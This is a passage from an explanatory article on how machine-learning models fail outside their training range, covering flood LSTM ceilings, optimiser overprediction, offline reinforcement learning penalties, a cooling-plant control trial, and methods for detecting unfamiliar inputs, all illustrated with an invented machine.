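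The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region did better. Sun and colleagues consider this an encouraging sign that a model can forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on examples from elsewhere. For the owner of the invented machine, the equivalent would be logs from a similar machine that someone had run until it tripped.

Averaging alone can't explain these results, because the versions were trained to do the same thing on different data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the growing errors on local records. But it covers only one model and one kind of event, so it does not support the general claim in Lerner and Cerf's account that neural networks cannot forecast beyond their training data.

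Newer models can do well on cyclones when their training data includes strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger lead over the ECMWF ensemble near cyclones than they did globally. The paper did not test models trained without strong cyclones, which is the situation Sun and colleagues created.

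### A ceiling on predicted floods

Some flood models have a cap that follows directly from their design. Many hydrologists predict river flow with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence of daily weather and carries information forward in a set of memory cells. Each cell has a value *c*, which the network passes through a tanh function and multiplies by a number *o* between 0 and 1. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the results:

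flow = *b* + Σ *wᵢ oᵢ* tanh(*cᵢ*).

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, as in the networks with flat predictions described earlier, so the predicted flow can never exceed *b* + Σ |*wᵢ*|. Training fixes *b* and the weights *wᵢ*, so this limit stays the same however much rain falls.

*Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) calculates the highest flow that LSTMs could predict after training on 196 Swiss catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. The paper measures flow in millimetres a day, the depth of the water if it were spread evenly over the catchment. The ceiling averaged 73 mm a day across five networks, so they could not reproduce the highest flow in their training data, 183 mm a day.

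The team then tested the networks with design storms, which are estimates of the rainfall expected at a place once in, say, 50 or 300 years. Engineers use them to plan structures such as flood defences. The test used 25 of the catchments that had a weather station inside or nearby. The team picked 201 days of heavy rain from the test records and replaced the real rain with design storms lasting one, three or five days.

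The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise it. In the three catchments with the largest predicted flows, one-day rainfall was on average 39% higher in the 300-year storm than in the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow rose by only 6%.

Hydrologists would instead expect flow to grow faster than rainfall, because a larger share of the rain usually runs off as the ground becomes saturated. However, the storms were invented, so there are no flow measurements to compare with, and the test can show only that the response is implausible. The team also changed only the rain, not the temperature or sunshine, which may have produced unusual combinations of inputs.

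Saturated memory cells are only part of the reason. On average, no more than about three-quarters of the cells were close to their limits during one-day storms, and heavier rain hardly changed that fraction. An LSTM also has gates, which control how much new information enters each cell and how much old information the cell keeps. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day storms, the gates either kept information about the extra rain out of the cells or discarded much of what the cells already held.

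The networks' design allows training to set a higher ceiling. But only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm, so the networks could do well on almost every day without matching those flows. Training larger networks on more data helped, but not enough.

| Network | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest prediction in design tests | Highest flow in training data |
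|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Baste and colleagues compared the LSTMs with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple physical model that tracks the water. The hybrid's predictions have no fixed ceiling. In the same three catchments, its predicted flow rose by 51% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, and its highest prediction was 144 mm. But its predicted flow rises roughly in proportion to rainfall, so it may also underestimate a flood from saturated ground.

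The LSTMs had done better than the hybrid on real data. In an ordinary test on later years, their median score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid. Their errors were also slightly smaller on the 201 heavy-rain days before the team replaced the rain. Someone choosing between the two models on past performance would have picked the LSTM, despite the ceiling on its predictions.

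Earlier work was more favourable to LSTMs. Frame and colleagues (2022) withheld the highest flows in US rivers from training and tested the models on extreme floods. According to Baste and colleagues, the LSTM beat one of two conventional hydrological models on the most extreme events and was only slightly worse than the other. Forcing the LSTM to conserve water, a basic physical law, reduced its skill on these floods. In a later study with the same test, a hybrid model was slightly better than an LSTM on the most extreme events. The LSTM did not predict the very high values that the other models did.

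These findings are compatible with a ceiling on an LSTM's predictions, because an LSTM can still predict most large floods well if they stay below the ceiling. Baste and colleagues found that the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid widened as the LSTM approached its highest predictions. Frame and colleagues showed that an LSTM can do well on real floods larger than those in its training data, but their test can't establish how it would respond to a storm much larger than any on record.

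## What happens when an optimiser chooses the operating point?

An optimiser is a program that searches a machine's permitted settings for the one with the best predicted result. When a model supplies those predictions, they determine which conditions the machine will face, whereas a weather model's forecasts have no influence on the weather.

Suppose the owner of the invented machine gives the rule "output = 2*s*" to an optimiser and allows any speed up to 100. Predicted output rises with speed, so the optimiser picks 100, where the predicted output is 200 units an hour. The machine would settle at 145 °C at that speed, but it trips first. If it starts from its steady temperature at speed 60, it runs for about 16 minutes and makes about 53 units. The rule would not have misled an operator who used it only to forecast output between speeds 40 and 60.

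Write f(*x*) for the true value of a setting *x* and e(*x*) for the model's error there. The model predicts f(*x*) + e(*x*), so the optimiser chooses

*x̂* = argmax [f(*x*) + e(*x*)].

A setting can win because it is good or because the model overrates it. If *x*\* is the best setting in reality, the prediction for *x̂* must be at least as high as the one for *x*\*, and rearranging gives

f(*x*\*) − f(*x̂*) ≤ e(*x̂*) − e(*x*\*).

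The loss from trusting the model is therefore at most the model's error at the setting it chooses minus its error at the best setting. An error that is the same at every setting causes no loss. For the machine, the error is zero at speed 79 and 200 units an hour at speed 100, so the loss in sustained output can be at most 200 units an hour. The actual loss is 158.

### Why good average accuracy is not enough

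An optimiser can choose badly even if the model is as likely to underestimate a setting's output as to overestimate it. For example, one familiar setting might yield 120 units an hour, which the model predicts exactly, while ten unfamiliar settings each yield 100. The model's errors on those ten are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20. There is an 82% chance that the model predicts more than 120 for at least one of them, so the optimiser usually picks a worse setting than the familiar one, and with a hundred unfamiliar settings it almost always does.

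Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the resulting overprediction a "selection tax". If the errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the winner among *N* candidates is overpredicted by at most 2σ√(ln *N*) on average, a bound that rises from 4.3σ for 100 candidates to 6.8σ for 100,000. They also prove that a model's R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when its top choice is the worst candidate available. This is possible because one badly overrated candidate among a million hardly changes the average error, but an optimiser searching all of them will select it.

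One proposal is to test the model on the candidates it selects. The tester draws a pool of candidates, lets the model pick one, measures that candidate's true value and repeats this with new pools. Ma and Zhao tried this with 432 fitted models on tasks where they already knew every correct answer. The test's results had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the models' actual performance in a search, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33.

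Those tasks included choosing designs and training settings for neural networks, where a bad choice wastes some computing time. For the invented machine, the same test requires running it at speed 100 for more than 16 minutes.

### Learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning can suffer from the same problem during training if it uses only a log of what another controller did. Many methods estimate Q, the total future reward expected after taking an action in a given state. For each logged step, they move the estimate towards

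reward + γ max Q(next state, action),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers every available action, including those that never occur in the log, so an overrated action affects the training target itself.

Suppose each step for the invented machine is an hour and γ is 0.9. If the model predicts 200 units for every future hour at speed 100, the discounted total is 2,000 units. An hour at speed 60 followed by a switch to 100 then appears to be worth 120 + 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,920 units. Switching to 79 instead would actually yield about 1,540. The error at speed 100 has inflated the estimated value of speed 60, even though the log has plenty of data there.

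Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one had chosen the actions in that data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon learned to choose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

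An agent that can act in the world would try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from a log never gets that correction. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restricted their agent to actions similar to the logged ones. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the controller that had generated the data.

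### Penalising unfamiliar actions

Another approach is to lower the model's estimates for unfamiliar actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training error:

α × (average Q of the actions the agent favours − average Q of the logged actions).

Training to reduce this penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that look attractive but are rare in the log, while holding up the estimated value of logged ones. If α is large enough, the agent should not overestimate its own performance. The team proved this for several simple kinds of model but not for deep networks in general.

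Their early experiments show how large the errors could be without such a penalty. The table gives the predicted value minus the true value for three Hopper logs. The comparison method trains 20 networks and uses their lowest prediction, which is also meant to be cautious.

| Hopper log | With the penalty | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| One mediocre controller | −7 | +885,000 |
| Mixed quality | −11 | +2,470 |
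| Mediocre and expert | −43 | +24,050 |

On the first log, the penalised agent scored 58, compared with 48 for the best earlier method, 29 for copying the logged behaviour and 1 for a standard algorithm. These results are from 2020, so they explain why researchers adopted penalties but do not indicate the best current scores.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to one-off design choices. During training, the program starts from a known design, takes 50 small steps in whatever direction raises the predicted score fastest, and lowers the prediction for the design it reaches. In a robot-body design task, optimising a model trained without this penalty gave a score of 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design already in the data.

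The penalty did not always help. On a DNA design task, optimising the ordinary model scored slightly higher than the conservative method (0.977 against 0.945). All these scores are for the best of 128 proposed designs. That measure suits a laboratory that can test 128 samples and discard the failures, but an owner with one machine may not be able to risk a failure.

Researchers still compare new methods with conservative objective models, as *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) does. *ROOT* (2025) reports that learned models still often predict erratically outside their training data, and that the amount of available data limits existing remedies.

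*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. For certain problems, no method can reliably find a good solution from a reasonable number of logged examples, because the examples contain too little information about where the optimum is. This is true even though a model can learn to predict accurately on average, and the optimum would be easy to find if the true function were known.

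The team proves that, for several standard search algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the search takes. Their method learns from sequences of improving designs that it assembles from the log. It had the best average rank of 25 methods across five benchmark tasks, 3.1, though it did not come first on every task. For the invented machine, a search from speed 60 to 100 passes the trip just above 79, where the logs cannot make the model accurate.

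### The price of caution

A penalty on unfamiliar settings also rules out some that are safe and better. Suppose the owner deducts β units from the predicted output for every point of speed above 60. The optimiser then maximises

2*s* − β(*s* − 60).

If β is below 2, the optimiser still chooses 100, and if β is above 2, it stays at 60. No value of β makes it choose 79. Staying at 60 is safe in these conditions, but it gives up 38 units an hour, nearly a quarter of what the machine could sustain.

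With a squared-distance penalty, *c*(*s* − 60)², the optimiser chooses a speed of 60 + 1/*c*. Setting *c* to 0.1 gives a speed of 70 and 140 units an hour, while 0.04 gives a speed of 85, at which the machine trips. A value of about 0.053 would give 79, but the owner would need to know the limit to choose that value.

Trabucco and colleagues describe the same trade-off. If their penalty is too weak, the model may still overrate new designs, and if it is too strong, the optimiser cannot move beyond the data. Staying close to the log is also less useful when the log records poor decisions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random actions in the log rose, although the smaller number of expert examples may explain part of the decline.

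Some engineers set a boundary instead of a penalty. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each proposed wing is from its 20 nearest training designs and caps that distance. The limit is easy to check, but a boundary that excludes speed 90 because it is far from the data may also exclude speed 70.

### Cooling two sites

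*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. An optimiser controlled one chiller plant at a university and another at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. These plants cool the water that carries heat out of the buildings.

Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Each combination had to satisfy 59 fixed rules about the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the values of 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. For a quantity with an upper limit *u*, the program kept a combination only if

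μ + σ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. This margin helps only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. From the remaining combinations, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding σ as a precaution. In 5% of decisions, it favoured promising settings on which the networks disagreed, to gather more informative data.

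The system and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, the team found savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The savings were smaller in warm weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was close to maximum capacity and there were fewer settings to choose from.

The new system kept within the 24 limits about as often as the old controller. Luo and colleagues designed the new system "to satisfy the observation constraints if the prediction model is correct". The search makes this condition harder to meet, because the setting that uses the least energy is often close to a limit. At times, for example, the system tried to let the chilled water get as warm as its 45 °F limit allowed. If prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a setting just over a limit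 would still pass the test about one time in six.

Such a filter would fail on the invented machine if it relied on the straight-line temperature model, which puts the fastest safe speed at 82 instead of 79. A margin of 4.4 °C would have been enough to keep the optimiser at 79, but nothing guarantees that the networks' predictions would differ by that much.

Using several networks worked better here than in the Hopper experiments, and the training method may be one reason. The cooling networks learned from what happened in the 15 minutes after each logged decision, so their training targets contained no maximum over untried actions. The team also retrained them every day, so new data could correct their errors.

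### What people had to correct

At first, the networks predicted well without using the settings they were supposed to help choose. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could achieve a low error from the sensor readings alone. The team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as how energy use should change if one chiller ran instead of two. They then cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and accepted a higher prediction error in some cases to get a model that responded correctly to the settings. They also discarded the old controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it as the new system had produced.

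The team used handwritten rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run, because chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A short horizon matters less when a controller can quickly reverse its decisions. The invented machine would reach only 89.4 °C after 15 minutes at speed 90. A controller using a 15-minute forecast would therefore allow that speed, but if it decided again every five minutes, it could still slow the machine down in time.

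Changes to equipment caused further problems. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the system learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the same setting would break the limit until the system adjusted.

The old controller took over if the system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and staff could also switch back to it at any time. Live experiments are still risky. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues built the simulator in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) partly because an agent exploring a real plant might overheat a critical facility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists reliance on accurate simulators among the main constraints on reinforcement learning.

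In the cooling trials, too, caution ruled out useful settings. Several times, the team found the old controller using settings that the new system would have chosen but was not allowed to, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. The old controller's record helped them see which constraints were too strict, but the owner of the invented machine has no record of anything above speed 60.

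## Can a system tell that it has left its training range?

An engineer can let a model predict anywhere, rather than confine it to a boundary around its logs, and add a detector, a separate calculation that flags predictions that may be unreliable. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) reports that models in several social applications often extrapolate without notice, and gives the example of a medical model whose patient is older than anyone in its training data.

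### Checks on the inputs

The simplest detector is a range check on each input, which would flag a speed of 90. Some engineers instead set the limits at three standard deviations either side of the average. The logged speeds have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 5.8, so this version would accept speeds up to about 67. Both versions check each input separately, so they miss new combinations of values that are each within range.

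The convex hull test catches some of these. It accepts a point **x** only if **x** is a weighted average of logged points **x***ᵢ*:

**x** = Σ λ*ᵢ* **x***ᵢ*, with every λ*ᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σ λ*ᵢ* = 1.

A test that checks only whether a new point lies within the logged range treats everything between the logged points as safe. If the logs covered speeds 40 to 45 and 55 to 60, the test would accept a speed of 50. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes an alternative that estimates how densely the training data surround a new point, and reports that this density correlates with errors in models of atoms.

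Leverage comes from linear regression. If X is the table of training inputs, the leverage of a new input **x** is

h = **x**ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹**x**,

and the fitted prediction there has a standard error of σ√h, where σ is the size of the random error in each reading. For a straight line fitted to 100 evenly spread log entries, h is 0.04 at speed 60 and 0.48 at speed 90. Chemists often set the alarm at three times the average leverage, which is 0.06 here and corresponds to a speed of 63.

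Leverage gives a reliable standard error only if the formula is right. With a thermometer error of 1 °C, the straight-line temperature model has a standard error of only 0.7 °C at speed 90, but its prediction is 19 °C too low. The standard error covers uncertainty about which straight line is best, but not the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a point is from the average, allowing for the way the inputs vary together:

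D² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ S⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the average input and S is the covariance matrix. With one input, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average, about 6.9 for speed 90. It is more useful with two. Suppose operators usually slowed the machine on hot days, so that speed and room temperature had a correlation of −0.9. A speed and a room temperature that were each 1.5 standard deviations above average could both pass a range check, but D would be 6.7. The same speed in a room 1.5 standard deviations cooler than average would give a D of only 1.5.

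The Mahalanobis distance D suits data that form a single oval cloud. If the data form two clusters, an empty point midway between them can have a D of zero. The distance also fails when an input never varied. If every log entry records a room temperature of 25 °C, the covariance matrix has no inverse. An engineer can fix this by dropping the temperature column, but then the distance can't detect a hot room, whereas a range check on that column would flag 26 °C.

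### Declaring where a model applies

Chemists routinely make such checks. They use models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and regulators sometimes consider these predictions. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, under which a model for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability".

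The principles do not prescribe a method for defining the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemistry, offers eleven methods, including the bounding box, the convex hull, leverage and nearest neighbours. But the explanatory notes mention limits on the chemical structures, properties and mechanisms of action a model can cover. Distance from the training data can't by itself establish the mechanism, so it would not reveal the invented machine's trip.

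A valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction for a particular substance, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added principles for assessing individual predictions. One is that the substance should fit within the model's domain.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they map a whole continent from a limited number of field samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed an "area of applicability" based on the distance to the nearest training case. They scale each input by its standard deviation, multiply it by its importance in the trained model and calculate a dissimilarity index for each new location:

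DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points.

They also calculate this index for the training data, measuring from each point to the nearest one in a different cross-validation group, and use the 95th percentile of those values as the cutoff. In 972 simulated mapping tasks with 25 to 100 sample points each, the average error inside the area defined by this cutoff closely matched the cross-validation error. Errors outside the area were considerably higher.

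For the invented machine, the average distance between two logged speeds is about 6.7, so speed 90 has an index of 30 / 6.7, or 4.5. With 100 evenly spaced entries, the cutoff would be about 0.03 and the area would end just above speed 60. This cutoff is very strict for dense logs, because the rule stays correct for another 19 points of speed.

The importance weights can also cause the index to miss a danger. If the room temperature had varied only between 24 and 26 °C in the training data, the model would have relied on it very little, and the index would give little weight to a 40 °C room. The nearest-neighbour distance can also mislead, because one stray training point makes the area around it look well covered. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which implements the method, therefore also counts how many training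 points lie within the cutoff distance.

A cutoff can be based on measured errors instead. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) chose its density cutoff to separate predictions with small errors from those with larger ones. This ties the alarm more closely to the size of the error, which is what the user cares about, but it requires cases in which the model was wrong, and the machine's logs contain none.

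### Uncertainty from the model itself

A Gaussian process, the model that returns to a default value far from its data, also produces a variance:

σ²(*x*) = k(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**.

The list **k** measures how closely the new input is related to each training input, K does the same for every pair of training inputs, and σₙ² is the noise in each reading. Far from the data, **k** is nearly zero and the predictive variance rises to its maximum. The formula does not include the recorded outcomes, although they usually influence the choice of kernel. Once the kernel is fixed, this variance is another measure of distance from the data.

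With a length scale of 5, the variance reaches its maximum well before speed 90. With a length scale of 30, a single exact reading at speed 60 would reduce the variance at 90 to 63% of the maximum, and more readings would reduce it further. Even the maximum may be too small. If the user sets it to the variance of the logged outputs, as is common, the 95% interval at speed 90 runs from about 77 to 123 units an hour, which excludes the machine's sustained output of zero at that speed.

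Ensembles are the usual choice for neural networks. An engineer trains M networks from different random starting points, each predicting an average μ*ₘ* and a variance σ*ₘ*². The combined variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σ*ₘ*² + (1/M) Σ (μ*ₘ* − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the M predictions. The first term is the random scatter the networks expect in the data, and the second is their disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this method the "de facto gold standard", citing benchmarks in which it beat approximate Bayesian methods, but notes that its lead narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated.

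The disagreement term is useful only if the networks differ where the training data don't determine the answer. For the invented machine, five ReLU networks might predict 179.2, 179.8, 180.1, 180.4 and 180.5 units an hour at speed 90. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, but all five are wrong by about 180. Forests of decision trees have the same problem, because every tree repeats its outermost value. Meyer and Pebesma show a random forest whose prediction interval stays the same width however far the input is outside the training data.

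An ensemble of different kinds of model would disagree more. A ReLU network, a decision tree and a Gaussian process could predict 180, 119 and 100 at speed 90. This disagreement would raise an alarm, but the models would also disagree at speed 70, where the straight line is right.

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of building an ensemble, with 100 models in each. The networks predicted the energy of carbon crystals stretched or compressed by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, predictions were good near the normal spacing, but under large compression or stretching, the spread of the ensembles' predictions often grew too slowly to reflect the errors. The results for diamond were worse. As the crystal stretched, the predicted energy levelled off when it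 should have risen, and the spread stayed small. The networks may have agreed because they all used tanh units, whose outputs flatten at large inputs.

*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites a similar finding for tungsten, where disagreement within an ensemble did not reveal errors caused by the form of the model itself. The cooling controller described earlier used ensemble disagreement as its safety margin, so it could miss the same kind of error.

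### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns the errors of any model into an interval. The user sets aside *n* calibration entries that played no part in training, and calculates the size of the model's error on each. For a 90% interval with 99 entries, let *q* be the 90th smallest error. The interval for a new case is

f(*x*) ± *q*.

If the new case comes from the same process as the calibration entries, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than *q*. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, provided that the new case and the calibration entries are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

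That assumption fails at speed 90. The straight-line temperature model has a *q* of about 1.7 °C, so its interval is 103 ± 1.7 °C, far below the true 122 °C. The interval for output is worse. Because the rule fits the logs exactly, *q* is zero, and the method returns 180 units an hour with no margin. The calibration errors don't reflect a mechanism that never operated while the owner was collecting the logs.

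*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured such a failure with five models that predict chronic kidney disease. The conformal predictions of four models met the 90% coverage target on test patients from the original dataset. On patients from a second dataset, the predictions of all five contained the right answer less than 25% of the time.

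Even under familiar conditions, the guarantee also holds only on average. If the filter had been clogged in 5% of the entries, 90% intervals could miss the true value in all of those entries and still meet their target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give poor coverage.

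Some versions relax the assumption. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration entry by

w(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_old(*x*),

the ratio of how common its input is now to how common it was before. This works if the new inputs overlap with the old ones and the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If the owner now ran the machine only at speed 90, every logged entry would have a weight of zero, and the correct interval would be infinitely wide. With the clogged filter, the speeds are as common as before, so all the weights stay at 1 and the interval does not change.

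*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) handles gradual change by giving recent data more weight. On Australian electricity records, its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended, over a period when the ordinary method fell far below that target. But those records included a steady supply of new outcomes, whereas no outcome at speed 90 would be available before the trip.

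The same ranking argument can be used to detect inputs outside the training range. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) suggests that conformal methods might warn a user who is about to extrapolate. A speed of 90 is further from the average than all 99 calibration speeds, which would happen only about 1 time in 100 if it came from the same process as they did.

### An unfamiliar input or a wrong prediction?

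Each of these detectors is meant to detect either unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. The table shows how the two don't always coincide for the invented machine.

| Condition | Predicted output | Sustained output | Range check on speed | Five ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 50, clean filter | 100 | 100 | no alarm | agree |
| Speed 70, clean filter | 140 | 140 | alarm | agree |
| Speed 90, clean filter | 180 | 0 | alarm | agree |
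| Speed 60, clogged filter | 120 | 0 | no alarm | agree |

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors for image and language classifiers do not establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Some measure how far a network's internal signals are from those in training, and others measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose.

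A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not have to learn the features that separate cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to its internal signals, the measure separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance. Detectors based on uncertainty can also mistake a familiar kind of image for an unfamiliar one when a photograph contains several objects, because more than one label may be right. In tests on 14 image networks, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

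Another argument against relying on ensembles and Bayesian methods to detect unfamiliar inputs is that the plausible models agree more closely as the training set grows, so their disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one experiment, detection got worse as researchers added familiar data. Models of how common each input is don't solve the problem either, because detection requires comparing how likely an input is under the old and new conditions, and the training data cover only the old ones.

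These criticisms apply less to the simplest checks. A range check on speed uses the raw input, so it doesn't depend on which features a network has learned. Uncertainty also need not disappear as data accumulate. A Gaussian process with the kernel e^(−*d*/ℓ) and a length scale of 5 keeps nearly all its variance at speed 90, however many entries the owner adds between 40 and 60. But Li and colleagues are right that recognising unfamiliar inputs is a separate task from predicting well. They also warn that detection can interfere with prediction. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.

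*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two questions can have different answers in practice. The researchers trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on fastback cars, then tested them on notchbacks and estates. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty: a Gaussian process, an ensemble of five networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar car receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

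| Method | Notchback detection | Rise in pressure error | Estate detection | Rise in pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.51 | 5% | 0.72 | 24% |
| Dropout | 0.45 | 5% | 0.65 | 18% |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 4% | 0.88 | 35% |

None of the methods reliably flagged the notchbacks as outside the training range, but this mattered little because the predictions for them were almost as good as for fastbacks. The ensemble flagged most estates, but its pressure uncertainty rose by only 11% while its error rose by 35%, so the warning was useful but didn't show how serious the problem was.

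The gap was larger in a test on wing sections. Tangsali and colleagues trained models on angles of attack from about −2.5° to 12.5° and tested them up to 2.5° beyond each end. The part of the Gaussian process's variance that measures unfamiliarity scored 0.91 for detection. The team also scaled the Gaussian process's total uncertainty to match its errors inside the training range, but its errors outside that range were typically 4.7 times as large as the scaled uncertainty implied.

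### What a thermometer adds

A detector that uses only speed cannot detect the clogged filter. A lower alarm threshold would not help, since it would flag every run at speed 60, whether or not the filter was clogged.

A thermometer makes the hidden variable partly visible. Suppose the filter clogs suddenly while the machine is running steadily at speed 60, and the alarm is set at 71.2 °C, three degrees above the highest steady temperature in the logs. The temperature then follows

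T(*t*) = 102.8 − 34.6 e^(−*t*/30),

so the alarm sounds after about 3 minutes and the machine trips after about 75. If the filter clogs by 1% a week instead, the alarm sounds after about 7 weeks, more than a year before the trip.

The new check can also raise an alarm when the output prediction is right. In a 40 °C room with a clean filter, the machine settles at 83.2 °C and keeps making 120 units an hour. A temperature range check misses a clogged filter at speed 40, because the machine settles at 59.6 °C, which is normal for the machine but not for that speed.

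To catch the second case, the owner can predict the temperature from the speed and raise an alarm when the reading differs too much. At speed 40 the prediction is 44.2 °C, which differs from the reading by more than 15 degrees. The prediction has to allow for the machine's slow cooling, because after a drop from speed 60 to 40 even a healthy machine would stay more than 3 degrees above 44.2 °C for about an hour.

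Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested this idea on a simulated chemical plant with 53 recorded variables. One of their five detectors used a separate linear regression to predict each variable from all the others. When the temperature of the condenser's cooling water changed, this detector correctly classified 99.7% of readings as normal or faulty, compared with 41% for a check of whether each variable was within three standard deviations of its average. The plant's automatic controls may explain the gap, since they can return individual readings to normal while the relationships between them remain altered.

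The regressions were less accurate on other faults. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy range of 80 to 100%, but in its detailed results five of the 17 faults are between 65 and 70%. The accuracy figures also combine false alarms with missed faults, so they do not show which kind of error an operator would face.

### False alarms and misses

Every detector needs a threshold, and adjusting it to reduce false alarms makes the detector miss more real departures from the training range. If the detector checks a reading every minute, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 72 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.1% still means one or two a day.

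*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at that 0.1% rate, using deliberately constructed disturbances. On a simulated chemical process, the classical statistical detectors caught every case of six of the seven disturbances, while neural detectors caught at least 89% of cases for only two of the seven. On measurements from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, detection rates fell by amounts that varied by detector and disturbance, and the neural detectors again did worst. The two processes differ, so the drop may not come entirely from the move to real data, but it is a reason to distrust detection rates measured only in a simulator.

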